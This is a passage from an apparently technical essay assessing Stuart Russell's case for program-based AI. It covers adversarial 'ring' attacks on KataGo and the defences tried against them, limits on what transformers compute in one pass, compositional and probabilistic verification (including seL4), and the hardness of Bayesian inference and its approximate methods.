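David Wu, KataGo's creator, proposed an explanation in an online discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. In a convolutional network, each layer passes information from each point to its neighbours. A simple way to count a group's liberties is to have each stone add its own to the total arriving from one side and pass the result to the other. This works on a chain of stones, even one with branches. But on a ring, the total comes back to stones that have already contributed, and they add their liberties again. A ring with two liberties might seem to have four, then six, and so look safe when it is about to be captured.

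Wu said he was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea. KataGo stopped misjudging positions when he edited them to break the ring, even if the group inside was still surrounded, which supports his explanation. He estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand, so the faulty method almost always gives the right answer in training. He also pointed out that human programmers easily make the same mistake by forgetting to record the points their code has already visited.

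KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from positions with rings, a share that later rose to a few tenths of a per cent. The original attack then stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which information can pass between distant parts of the board within one layer. The first row below comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues:

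| Defence | Attack trained against it | Visits per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on rings, to May 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on rings, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on rings, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on rings, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
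| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did increase the resources that attacks needed, and the 4 per cent shows that search can help a great deal. But even 512 visits is well above the 64 at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman, and no defence withstood every new attacker.

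Russell told the Senate that the Go result suggests superhuman performance may sometimes be illusory, because networks may fail in situations unlike their training data. A shortage of examples is part of the explanation, since a small number of practice games with rings stopped the original attack. But it doesn't explain why the improved networks kept losing to rings of a different size or with a different group inside, which people find no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the networks fail to represent a feature that amateurs learn easily, even after many examples in which that feature decides the game.

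That is evidence that these networks lack the concept, but not that a network couldn't represent it, since we have seen that a circuit for finding groups exists. The vision transformer misjudged rings even on an 11 by 11 board, where having too few layers is an unlikely cause. Its failure also shows that convolution can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that practises only against itself meets an opponent with the same blind spots. They think training against a much wider range of attacks might eventually work. Most likely, training produced an approximate rule that agrees with the real one in nearly all normal games, and the extra examples fixed some of that rule's errors without replacing it.

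The "gift" attack shows that supplying a concept may not be enough either. In it, KataGo gives away two stones for no reason and then cannot recapture, because a rule forbids repeating an earlier position. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network has an input that marks the moves the rule forbids, yet it still made the mistake.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Large language models are transformers too, and William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a limited kind of circuit can reproduce anything a transformer computes in one pass. These circuits belong to a class called TC⁰. They have the same number of layers however long the input is, their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and their gates can take majority votes as well as compute "and", "or" and "not". The proof assumes that the precision of the numbers inside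 the transformer grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.

Most complexity theorists believe that no circuits of this kind can decide, for every graph (a set of points joined by links), whether two given points are connected, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer can do so in a single pass for graphs of all sizes, whatever its training. Intuitively, following a long path takes many steps in sequence, and a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

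This limit doesn't favour first-order logic over networks. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed how to translate any such transformer into a sentence of first-order logic with one added quantifier, meaning "for most". Without that quantifier, first-order logic is weaker than TC⁰ and cannot express that the number of stones on a board is odd. The theorem also concerns inputs that grow without limit, so it can't explain why a network fails on a 19 by 19 board.

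But a language model doesn't have to answer in one pass. Each piece of text it generates becomes part of the input for the next pass, so it can write down an intermediate result and continue from there. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that when the number of these steps can grow as a power of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, including connectivity. If the number of steps grows only logarithmically, they add little. Like the universal approximation theorem, this result shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

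In practice, models can still lose track of the current state. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (2026), which trained a language model to play Go, reports that such models find it harder to follow the position as the list of moves gets longer. KataGo doesn't have this problem because its network receives the current board directly. A conventional program would avoid it by updating a stored board after every move.

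### Russell's argument and models that write code

Russell made the argument again ahead of the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, saying that the field was "stuck in a paradigm" of training circuits (Hindustan Times, *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble*). He argued that more expressive approaches based on programs would need far less energy and data. In his interview with ERR Novaator, he recalled that before general-purpose computers existed, people wired up circuits for particular calculations, and that they switched to writing programs as soon as they could. He finds it strange that AI researchers have gone back to circuits.

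The history can also support the other side. A computer's processor is itself a fixed circuit, but it can run any program because it works repeatedly on the contents of a memory. A language model that writes out its reasoning and reads it back works in a loosely similar way. Russell accepts part of this in the same interview, saying that reasoning lets a network do more work than it could in half a millisecond. Developers also now give models tools for writing and running code. A model with these tools can turn the two rules for connected stones into a few lines of code that, if correct, will find the groups on a board of any size.

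So Russell is right that companies train circuits, but the systems they build from them are no longer just circuits. The limits on a single pass don't determine what a model can do when it can reason at length and run programs. His claim about energy and data is harder to test, since nobody has built a program-based system of comparable generality.

His objection still applies to whatever stays in the weights. The network has to recognise that a problem calls for a program, write the right one and interpret the result, and it can fail at any of these steps, as KataGo's network failed with rings. It might also write code that contains the mistake Wu described and so works on chains but fails on rings. But a programmer who finds that mistake can fix it for every ring on every board by correcting a line or two, whereas KataGo's developers had not managed an equivalent repair after well over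 a year of extra training.

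## What compositional semantics gives to verification

A programmer who corrects the rule for connected stones doesn't have to re-examine the rest of the Go program, as long as the rest depends on the rule only through its output. Engineers who want to establish the safety of a large system from its parts need something similar to hold throughout the system, and compositionality is the exact form of that requirement.

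### What compositional means

Write ⟦a⟧ for the meaning of an expression a. A semantics is compositional if, for every way of joining expressions, some fixed function F gives the meaning of the result from the meanings of the parts:

⟦a joined to b⟧ = F(⟦a⟧, ⟦b⟧)

So replacing a part with another that has the same meaning never changes the meaning of the whole, just as replacing "3 + 4" with "7" leaves the value of a longer sum unchanged.

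Probabilities alone fail this test. Suppose a car's brakes fail on 1 per cent of days and its steering also fails on 1 per cent of days. The chance that both fail on the same day could be anything from zero to 1 per cent, so no function of the two numbers can give it. We can instead take the meaning of each statement to be the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Both systems then fail in exactly the worlds that belong to both sets, and a distribution over worlds gives the probability of that happening. This is one reason a probabilistic program needs a distribution over complete worlds and not just a failure rate for each part.

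People often confuse compositionality with modularity. A system is modular if people can build, test and replace its parts separately. Household appliances are modular, but if their descriptions say only that the kettle boils water and the heater warms the room, nobody can work out that running both will blow a fuse. If the descriptions also gave the current each appliance draws, they would be compositional for this purpose, because the currents add up.

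Readability and interpretability also differ from compositional semantics. A text is readable if a person can follow it, and a system is interpretable if a person can work out what its inner states represent and why it produces its outputs. Each layer of a neural network means a function, and two layers in a row mean the second function applied to the result of the first. The network therefore has a compositional semantics, even though it is neither readable nor interpretable. The idiom "kick the bucket" is easy for English speakers to read but isn't compositional, because its meaning doesn't come from the meanings of "kick" and "bucket".

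Compositionality alone doesn't distinguish the systems Russell wants from the ones he wants to replace. A safety case needs meanings that compose and that cover the property at stake, such as whether a car will stop for pedestrians.

### Chaining guarantees

Assume-guarantee reasoning is the standard way to build a proof about a whole system from proofs about its parts. For each part, engineers state a condition on its inputs (the assumption) and a property the part will have whenever that condition holds (the guarantee). They prove separately for each part that the guarantee follows from the assumption, then check that each part's guarantee implies the next part's assumption, which lets them chain the proofs together.

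Mertens, Quatmann and Katoen (2025), in *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata*, illustrate the method with a sender, a radio channel and a receiver, all of them unreliable:

1. The sender's message collides with another with a probability below 0.1.
2. If the probability of a collision is below 0.1, the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8.
3. If the channel broadcasts the message with a probability of at least 0.8, the receiver gets it with a probability of at least 0.7.

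Together these statements establish that the message arrives with probability at least 0.7, without requiring a model of all three parts at once. Each statement must hold for every value of the unknown quantities, such as the level of interference, within an agreed range, and for every strategy, meaning every way of making the choices that the model leaves open.

The same approach can bound the probability of failure. Suppose a vehicle has a detector that reports obstacles, a planner that decides how hard to brake, and brakes that carry out the decision. On any given trip, they fail with probabilities of at most 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ respectively, provided that their assumptions hold (the numbers are invented). The planner assumes that the detector has worked, and the brakes assume that both have. We can sort the trips on which the vehicle fails by which part failed first:

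P(vehicle fails) ≤ P(detector fails) + P(detector works, planner fails) + P(both work, brakes fail)

≤ 10⁻⁶ + 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁴ = 1.11 × 10⁻⁴

The calculation doesn't assume that failures are independent. A power cut might disable all three parts at once, but the sum counts that trip only once, under the detector.

Now suppose the detector's guarantee assumes a clean lens, and the lens is clean on only 99 per cent of trips. The proof tells us nothing about the other 1 per cent, so we have to allow for failure on all of them:

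P(vehicle fails) ≤ 0.01 + 1.11 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 0.0101

This bound is about 91 times higher than the previous one, and even perfect parts would only lower it to 0.01. The vehicle may still work well with a dirty lens, but someone would have to prove that separately. Most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the clean-lens assumption fails, so adding a lens wiper would help more than improving the brakes.

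Reasoning part by part can also give needlessly cautious answers. In another example from Mertens and colleagues, it certifies a two-part system only if an unknown probability p is at most 0.1. Analysing the two parts together shows that the system meets the requirement for any p up to 0.25.

### Proving facts about probabilistic programs

One family of tools works backwards through a program. The user picks a quantity to measure when the program ends, and the tool calculates its average value as seen from just before the last instruction, then from before the one preceding it, and so on back to the start. At a coin flip it averages the results of the two branches. To find the probability of an event, the user measures a quantity that is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. If wp[P](f) is the average of f as seen from before program P runs, then for P followed by Q:

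wp[P; Q](f) = wp[P](wp[Q](f))

This rule is compositional, since the meaning of the longer program depends only on the meanings of P and Q.

Loops are harder because nobody knows in advance how many times they will run. *Caesar* (Schröer, Batz and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that uses invariants to handle them. For an upper bound, an invariant is a formula whose average value doesn't rise when the loop runs once more, and whose value is at least the measured quantity when the loop stops. The invariant's value before the loop starts is then an upper bound on the answer.

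One example program flips a fair coin repeatedly, adds 1 to a counter c for every head, and stops at the first tail. We want to prove that, on average, c ends up at most 1 above its starting value. Caesar rejects the formula c + 1 as an invariant. Its value is c + 2 after a head and c + 1 after a tail, so its average after one flip is c + 1.5, which is higher than before. A valid invariant equals c + 1 while the loop is running and c once it has stopped, because its average after one flip is (c + 2)/2 + c/2 = c + 1, the same as before. This calculation covers every starting value and any number of flips, which testing could not do.

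Schröer and colleagues also apply Caesar to a protocol that sends packets over a noisy channel and gives up if one packet fails too many times in a row. Each attempt fails with probability 0.01. The probability of giving up is at most

1 − (1 − 0.01^tries)^packets

For a thousand packets with up to three tries each, that is about one in a thousand. Other case studies include random walks and Ben-Or's consensus protocol, in which computers flip coins to help reach agreement even if some of them fail. These are demanding proofs about short algorithms. The field has no stable set of benchmark problems, so it's hard to identify the largest program verified this way.

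Caesar's users have to choose a proof rule for each loop and usually supply the invariant, although its developers plan to automate some of this work, partly with language models. No verifier can succeed on every program, because even deciding whether a probabilistic program stops with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem, which is already undecidable. The developers also expect difficulties with machine learning software, which relies heavily on continuous distributions. Conditioning on evidence is outside the core of Caesar's language and requires additional proof rules. NET-VISA needs both continuous quantities and conditioning on evidence, and none of the listed case studies resembles it.

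Probabilistic model checking takes a more mechanical approach. The tool lists every state a system can reach, writes an equation for each, and solves the equations. Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, demonstrate it on a children's game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. Four faces of the die show a type of fruit, one shows a basket that lets the player pick any fruit, and one moves the raven. Suppose one cherry is left and the raven is one step away. The cherry and the basket win the game, the raven loses it, and the other three faces change nothing. The probability x of winning therefore satisfies

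x = 2/6 + (3/6)x

so x is 2/3. When players have a choice, the equation takes the best option, and the solution includes an optimal strategy. A simplified game with two kinds of fruit has 90 states and the full game has about 22,500.

Real systems are much larger. The survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) mentions models of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states, which the three and a colleague had analysed by 2006. The models were manageable because they were very regular, which let software store repeated patterns compactly. The survey also describes how researchers at the engineering company ABB evaluated the reliability of an industrial control system with over 100 components.

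Less regular systems can exhaust a computer's memory much sooner. In *Probabilistic Verification for Modular Network-on-Chip Systems*, Waddoups, Boe and colleagues (2025) modelled the grid of routers that carries data packets around a computer chip. They took ten and a half minutes to check that the routing was correct in all 3,446,073 states of a 2 by 2 grid, but the same check on a 3 by 3 grid ran out of memory on a machine with 132 gigabytes. They simulated random runs of the model to estimate how often bursts of traffic would disturb the power supply in grids up to 8 by 8. This is a form of testing, and they note that rare events may require hundreds of thousands of runs.

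### What the seL4 proof covers

The best-known example of verified software is probably seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009 a team in Sydney completed a proof that the kernel's C code, fewer than 10,000 lines, behaves only as its formal specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as kernel crashes and writes outside the intended memory area. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) says that such work has taken "gargantuan effort" and looks to AI to write verified code and proofs much faster.

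*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of AI safety research priorities that Russell helped plan, describes formal verification as giving a 100 per cent guarantee "given specified assumptions". The original proof of the seL4 kernel assumed that the C compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the start-up code were correct, and that the processor behaved as its model described. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors by checking the compiled machine code directly, but kept the assumption about the hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which steal secrets by exploiting the way processors run instructions ahead of time. A proof that uses a processor model without this behaviour cannot rule out such attacks, even if every line of the kernel is correct.

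The proof also covers only the kernel, so a flight-control program running on seL4 can still crash the aircraft. But engineers who verify that program can rely on the kernel to stop the entertainment system from overwriting its memory, so they don't have to study the entertainment system. Compositional verification can save this kind of work, and Song and colleagues list it as a research aim, with chains of verified components that start from the hardware.

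A kernel is an unusually good candidate for proof because most of its inputs are requests in a fixed digital format, and its specification can define the right response to each request. Song and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems will behave.

### From understood parts to an understood whole

Parts that people fully understand can still behave unexpectedly when they react to each other. In 2011 two Amazon booksellers used automatic pricing programs. One set its price at about 0.998 times its rival's, to be slightly cheaper, and the other at about 1.27 times its rival's. Each round of adjustments raised the prices by about 27 per cent, and a biology book about flies eventually cost more than $23 million.

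Russell's defenders can reply that this was predictable, since anyone who knew both rules could have multiplied 0.998 by 1.27 and seen that the price would keep growing. Assume-guarantee reasoning can also handle loops, but it needs care. If each of two parts works correctly only if the other does, it's possible that neither will. The circular rule that Mertens and colleagues prove avoids this by requiring one part to satisfy a first condition without any help. The other part uses that condition to guarantee a second one, which the first part then uses to guarantee the final property.

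This reply works when the designers know everything in the loop. Song and colleagues point out that a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, because those cars may not behave as people do. Its designers may have proved it safe assuming other drivers behave like people, but they can't stop a competitor from selling cars that don't.

Engineers also have to understand how they join the parts. Waddoups and colleagues modelled a chip by joining copies of a single router, and at first each copy ran at its own speed. A packet could therefore pass through two routers in one clock cycle, which is impossible on the real chip. The fault was in how the routers were joined, not in the design of any single router. The team discovered it when they tried to verify the assembled network, and fixed it by making the routers wait for one another at each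 step.

Another objection is that the number of states multiplies as parts are added. Ten parts with 100 states each can have 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, combined states, ten billion times as many as a Bluetooth model with ten billion states. A general-purpose agent would have many more parts. This is the main problem that assume-guarantee reasoning addresses, because it lets engineers examine the parts one at a time without listing their combinations. Researchers have also developed ways to analyse parts that run one after another and combine the results. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends this approach to goals that a system must reach again and again.

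The saving depends on finding conditions between the parts that are weak enough for one part to guarantee and strong enough for the next to rely on. These conditions are often short when the parts exchange little information, as a sender and a receiver do. If a planner draws on everything an agent knows, the condition on that knowledge could be almost as complicated as the agent. Some methods search for conditions automatically, but no published proof of this kind covers anything close to a general-purpose agent.

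Planning creates a different problem, because a planner searches for unusual actions and may find ones that exploit errors in its world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that has learned mostly from the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but forklifts it has never seen use the same route. Searching for the best route makes such errors much more likely to affect what the robot does. Suppose it compares 10,000 routes, and its model is wrong about ten dangerous ones, which look safe and faster than all the others. A random choice would land on one of these ten once in a thousand times, but a planner that wants the fastest safe route will choose one every time. Engineers who measured the model's accuracy on random routes would badly underestimate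 the danger.

Model checkers give defenders a good answer to surprises that the model includes, because they can prove that a property holds for every possible strategy, including those no designer thought of. For surprises that the model leaves out, Delgrange proposes that a verifier track where the model is reliable and mark other routes as uncertified. The robot would then stay in the corridor until it had more evidence about the shortcut. His paper is a research agenda, though, and he says that current estimates of a model's error are conservative and often assume that new data will come from the same situations. That assumption fails when a robot starts using a new route. Even if the method works, the robot will sometimes have to give up a good plan because nobody has checked it.

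The remaining difficulty is what the symbols refer to. A programmer could replace `Honest` with `Q17` throughout Russell's Sybil program, and the program would define the same distribution with one name changed. The formal semantics connects the symbol to a variable in a mathematical model but doesn't connect the variable to honesty. In cognitive science, the general question of how symbols get connected to the world is called the symbol grounding problem. The connection can also break after the program is in use. `Owner` is supposed to identify the person behind an account, but people sell accounts. If the program still lists the original owner, a proof about what `Owner` implies remains valid but no longer applies to the person using the account.

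Defenders can fairly reply that neural networks have a worse version of this problem, since nobody has stated what most of their internal numbers are supposed to represent. With a named symbol, people at least know what to check. They can investigate a sample of accounts, estimate how often `Owner` is wrong, and include that error rate in the safety case, as we did with the dirty lens. If a neural network supplies the symbol from raw data, they need a similar contract for the network.

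But the error rate then comes from testing, not proof, and ruling out very rare mistakes in `Owner` takes as many failure-free trials as ruling out equally rare failures of a whole system. Having parts still helps in practice because one symbol may be much easier to check than a whole system, and the results remain useful when someone redesigns another part.

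## The computational cost of Bayesian inference

Even if every symbol in a model refers to the right thing, a computer still has to work out what the evidence implies. For the urn, this meant adding up the probabilities of seven worlds. In general, P(Q | E), the probability of a statement Q given evidence E, is the total probability of the worlds where Q and E are both true divided by the total probability of the worlds where E is true.

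The number of worlds doubles with every yes-or-no variable. A model with 100 such variables has 2¹⁰⁰ worlds, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that checked a billion worlds per second would need 40 trillion years to check them all. The program that defines these worlds may fit on a page and have an exact meaning, yet be of no practical use for computing an answer.

### What the hardness theorems cover

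Listing every world is a crude method, but no known method of exact inference is fast for every Bayesian network. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in these networks is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem in NP, a large class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Most experts think no method can solve an NP-hard problem quickly in every case.

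*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Huggins, 2013) outlines the proof, which turns logical formulas into networks. For example, the formula "(A or B) and (not-A or C)" becomes a network in which A, B and C are independent flips of a fair coin and a fourth variable, F, is true exactly when the formula is. Four of the eight combinations of A, B and C satisfy the formula, so P(F) is 1/2. For a formula with hundreds of variables, P(F) is above zero only if some combination satisfies it, and finding out whether one exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

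Exact inference also gives the number of combinations that satisfy the formula, and computer scientists believe that counting solutions is much harder than finding one. Roth (1993) proved in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* that counting is intractable even for some very simple if-then rules. Without probabilities, a computer can reason with such rules in time proportional to their length, so adding probabilities to a logical language can make reasoning in it intractable.

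Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating P(Q | E) is NP-hard in general, and that randomised algorithms can't do it efficiently unless they can also solve every problem in NP efficiently. A small example shows why even a rough answer is hard to get. Take a formula F with n variables and an unrelated event D with probability 1/4ⁿ, and suppose we learn that F or D is true. If nothing satisfies F, then D must have happened, so its probability is now 1. If at least one combination of values satisfies F, then F had a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ, so the probability of D is now at most 1/2ⁿ, which is almost zero when n is large. We could therefore tell whether F can be satisfied even from an estimate that was off by 0.4.

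The difficulty comes from the evidence. Without evidence, a computer can estimate P(Q) by running the program about 18,500 times and counting how often Q is true. With 95 per cent confidence, the estimate will be within one percentage point of the right answer, however many variables there are.

Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010), in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability*, constructed pairs of random quantities that a program can generate to any desired accuracy, but for which no program can compute the distribution of one given the other. Computing it would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Therefore, no inference procedure can work for every probabilistic program, even with unlimited time. This difficulty arises when the evidence E is the exact value of a continuous quantity. Any exact value has probability zero, so the formula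 P(Q | E) = P(Q and E) / P(E) becomes 0/0.

Ackerman and his co-authors also found that conditioning is computable if the observed quantity is discrete, if the model has a computable density, or if independent noise with a sufficiently smooth density affects the measurement. Real instruments are noisy, so many scientific models meet the last condition. But "computable" only means that the computation eventually finishes, which might take trillions of years.

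### Structure that makes inference easy

All these theorems concern the worst case, and many useful models are far easier. Suppose 100 yes-or-no variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. A computer can find the distribution of the second variable from the first:

P(x₂) = P(x₂ | x₁ = yes) × P(x₁ = yes) + P(x₂ | x₁ = no) × P(x₁ = no)

The algorithm can then discard the first variable and use the distribution of the second to compute that of the third. Each of the 99 steps takes four multiplications, so the whole calculation takes about 400 multiplications instead of a sum over 10³⁰ worlds.

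The junction-tree algorithm extends this idea to networks with loops by treating groups of variables together. A network's treewidth measures how large these groups have to be. If the treewidth is w, the largest group has w + 1 variables, which can take 2ʷ⁺¹ combinations of values. A chain has treewidth 1. A 10 by 10 grid in which each variable interacts with its neighbours has treewidth 10, so its largest group has only 2,048 combinations. For a 100 by 100 grid, the number is again above 10³⁰.

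*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) proves that no pattern of connections other than low treewidth guarantees fast inference, under two mathematical assumptions, one of which other mathematicians have since proved. Some models with high treewidth can still be easy, because the theorem only establishes that each such family of networks is hard for some choice of probabilities. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) shows that random networks lose low treewidth while they are still sparse. Designers may not know whether a network has low treewidth, since estimating treewidth is itself NP-hard, according to *Advances in Learning Bayesian Networks of Bounded Treewidth* (2014).

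Open-universe models are particularly likely to have high treewidth. In radar tracking, for example, if nobody knows which aircraft produced which blip, every blip may depend on every aircraft.

The difficulty of inference depends on a model's probabilities as well as its connections. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, note that their hardness result applies to networks with conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. They found an efficient randomised algorithm for networks without such extreme probabilities. As Huggins explains the condition, the probability of any value of a variable must not change by too large a factor when the variable's parents change. Rules without exceptions, such as one login per honest person in Russell's Sybil program, violate this condition because they make some values impossible. Such rules help make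 first-order languages concise, but they can also make inference hard.

### Approximate methods

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, moves at random from world to world so that, in the long run, it spends time in each world in proportion to its posterior probability. The usual version is the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm:

1. Start in a world s that is consistent with the evidence.
2. Propose a changed world s′, which the proposal method chooses with probability q(s′ | s).
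3. Move to s′ with probability min(1, p(s′)q(s | s′) / p(s)q(s′ | s)), and otherwise stay in s.
4. Repeat, and report the fraction of steps in which Q was true.

Step 3 uses only the ratio of two worlds' probabilities, so the enormous sum over all worlds cancels out.

Milch and Russell (2012), in *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures*, adapted the algorithm to BLOG, where worlds contain different numbers of objects. To match citations to publications, for example, a move can merge two supposed publications into one or split one into two. An earlier program written for this task recovered between 93 and 97 per cent of the true groups of citations exactly. The general-purpose version supports the same moves and takes a similar amount of time. It saves work by using partial worlds, which omit irrelevant details such as the titles of publications that nobody cited. Milch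 and Russell proved that the answers converge to the right ones if the partial worlds don't overlap, together cover every world consistent with the evidence, and each determine whether Q is true. The chain must also be able to get from any partial world to any other.

A chain that converges in the long run can still give badly wrong answers in a shorter run. Suppose, for illustration, that two very different explanations are equally probable, but the chain crosses between them only about once in ten million steps. About nine out of ten runs of a million steps will never cross, and will put all the probability on one explanation. BLOG's default sampler had a related problem, because it proposed new values for a variable without considering the evidence that depended on it. Arora, de Salvo Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, called its progress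 "unacceptably slow" on many standard models. They extended Gibbs sampling to open-universe models, so that the sampler takes the evidence into account when choosing each new value.

They also found that an older form of Gibbs sampling could fail completely. In their example, a radar detects an aircraft that is either a plane or a helicopter, and only helicopters have a rotor length. If the sampler starts with a plane, it sets the rotor length to "null", which is impossible for a helicopter, so it never switches to a helicopter, however long it runs.

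Importance sampling draws worlds from a convenient distribution, called the proposal, and weights them to correct for the difference between the proposal and the target distribution. If the target makes a world three times as probable as the proposal does, each sample of that world counts three times. Likelihood weighting, the simplest version for probabilistic programs, runs the program forwards and weights each world by how probable it makes the evidence.

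Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many samples this takes. The answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the proposal matches the target:

D = Σ target(x) × ln(target(x) / proposal(x))

The sum is over all worlds x, and the divergence D is measured in nats. When the logarithms of the weights cluster around their average, about eᴰ samples are necessary and sufficient. A divergence of 10 nats requires about 22,000 samples, 20 nats about 5 × 10⁸, and 40 nats about 2 × 10¹⁷. The divergences of independent parts of a model add, so the numbers of samples they require multiply. If each of 100 independent variables contributes 0.2 nats, the total is 20 nats, and with 200 variables it is 40.

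With likelihood weighting, D measures how much the system has learned from the evidence. Twenty nats is the information in about 29 yes-or-no answers. Better sensors can make inference harder because they can increase D. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) analyses this effect as measurements become more precise or the number of dimensions grows.

With a well-chosen proposal, importance sampling can estimate very small probabilities from few samples. The probability of getting at least 90 heads in 100 fair coin flips is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, which is too small to estimate by flipping fair coins. If the sampler simulates a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and weights the results to correct for the bias, about 500 samples typically give an answer within 10 per cent. Engineers can use the same method to estimate the probability of rare failures if they know roughly how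 the failures happen.

Sequential Monte Carlo, also known as particle filtering, suits evidence that arrives over time. It keeps a population of sampled worlds, weights them after each new reading, then copies those with high weights and discards those with low weights. This avoids wasting computation on worlds that the evidence has made improbable. But a hypothesis with a prior probability of one in 10,000 will usually be missing from a population of 1,000 worlds. Unless the algorithm can also propose new worlds, it can't recover the missing hypothesis, even if later evidence overwhelmingly favours it.

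Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. It picks a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves, and adjusts a member q until it is as close as possible to the posterior. The method relies on the identity

ln P(E) = [average under q of ln p(x, E) − ln q(x)] + D(q ‖ posterior)

where D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The left side doesn't depend on q, so raising the bracketed term lowers the divergence. Since the divergence is never negative, the bracketed term is also a lower bound on ln P(E). But P(E) is unknown, so the user can't tell how much divergence remains. Even a small divergence can hide a serious error. If the posterior has two equally likely and well-separated peaks, a curve that fits one peak perfectly and ignores the other has a divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

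### Error bounds and assurance

An engineer might prove that a car will be safe if it brakes whenever the posterior probability of a pedestrian ahead exceeds 0.1 per cent. If the exact posterior is 1 per cent but the sampler never generates a world with a pedestrian, the estimate will be zero and the car won't brake. The proof is still valid, but it assumes the exact posterior, and the car acted on an approximation. A safety case therefore needs a bound on the inference error as well as a sound model.

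| Method | What a finite run guarantees |
|---|---|
| Junction tree | The exact answer, if the treewidth is low enough for the algorithm to finish |
| Approximate counting | A relative error below a chosen limit, with a chosen confidence |
| Interval bounds | Certain upper and lower limits, which may be too far apart to be useful |
| Importance sampling, sequential Monte Carlo | A confidence statement, if someone can bound the weights in advance |
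| MCMC | Nothing, unless someone has proved how fast the chain converges |
| Variational inference | A lower bound on P(E), but no limit on the error in the answer |

In practice, people often judge convergence from the samples themselves. The usual test for importance sampling estimates the variance of the result from the weights and stops when it is small. Chatterjee and Diaconis show how this can fail, using 100 flips of a fair coin to represent a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. More than half of the target distribution lies at 70 heads or above, but a run of 1,000 samples has only about a 4 per cent chance of including any such result. In a run that misses them all, nearly all the weights are tiny, so the estimated variance is small and the run passes the test. Chatterjee and Diaconis also proved that, for any chosen tolerance, the test is very likely to be passed by some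 fixed number of samples, however hard the problem is. That number is astronomically large, so the proof matters more in principle than in practice, but the test fails in the coin example at realistic sizes.

Approximate counting has a usable bound for models with discrete variables. It turns inference into counting the solutions of a logical formula. The algorithm adds random constraints that each remove about half of the solutions, until few enough remain to list. A SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, lists them, and the algorithm scales up their count to estimate the total. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019) note in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations* that the number of calls to the solver grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. It also grows with the logarithm of the required confidence, so lowering the chance of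 a bad answer from 5 per cent to one in a million takes less than five times as many calls. That chance can be included in a sum like the one that bounded the vehicle's failures in the previous section. Each call may take exponential time, though solvers are fast on many practical problems.

Chakraborty and colleagues argue that several other popular ways of relaxing the problem, such as allowing a fixed absolute error, don't make it easier in the worst case. For decisions that compare a probability with a limit, they propose leaving a gap where either decision is allowed. For example, a system might have to reject any risk above two in a million and accept any below one in a million, but be free to do either in between. They prove that this is easier, given a SAT solver, and show that it still limits the error. Their comparison excludes methods without error bounds, such as MCMC runs that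 stop early. They consider such methods inappropriate for uses like diagnosing a life-threatening disease.

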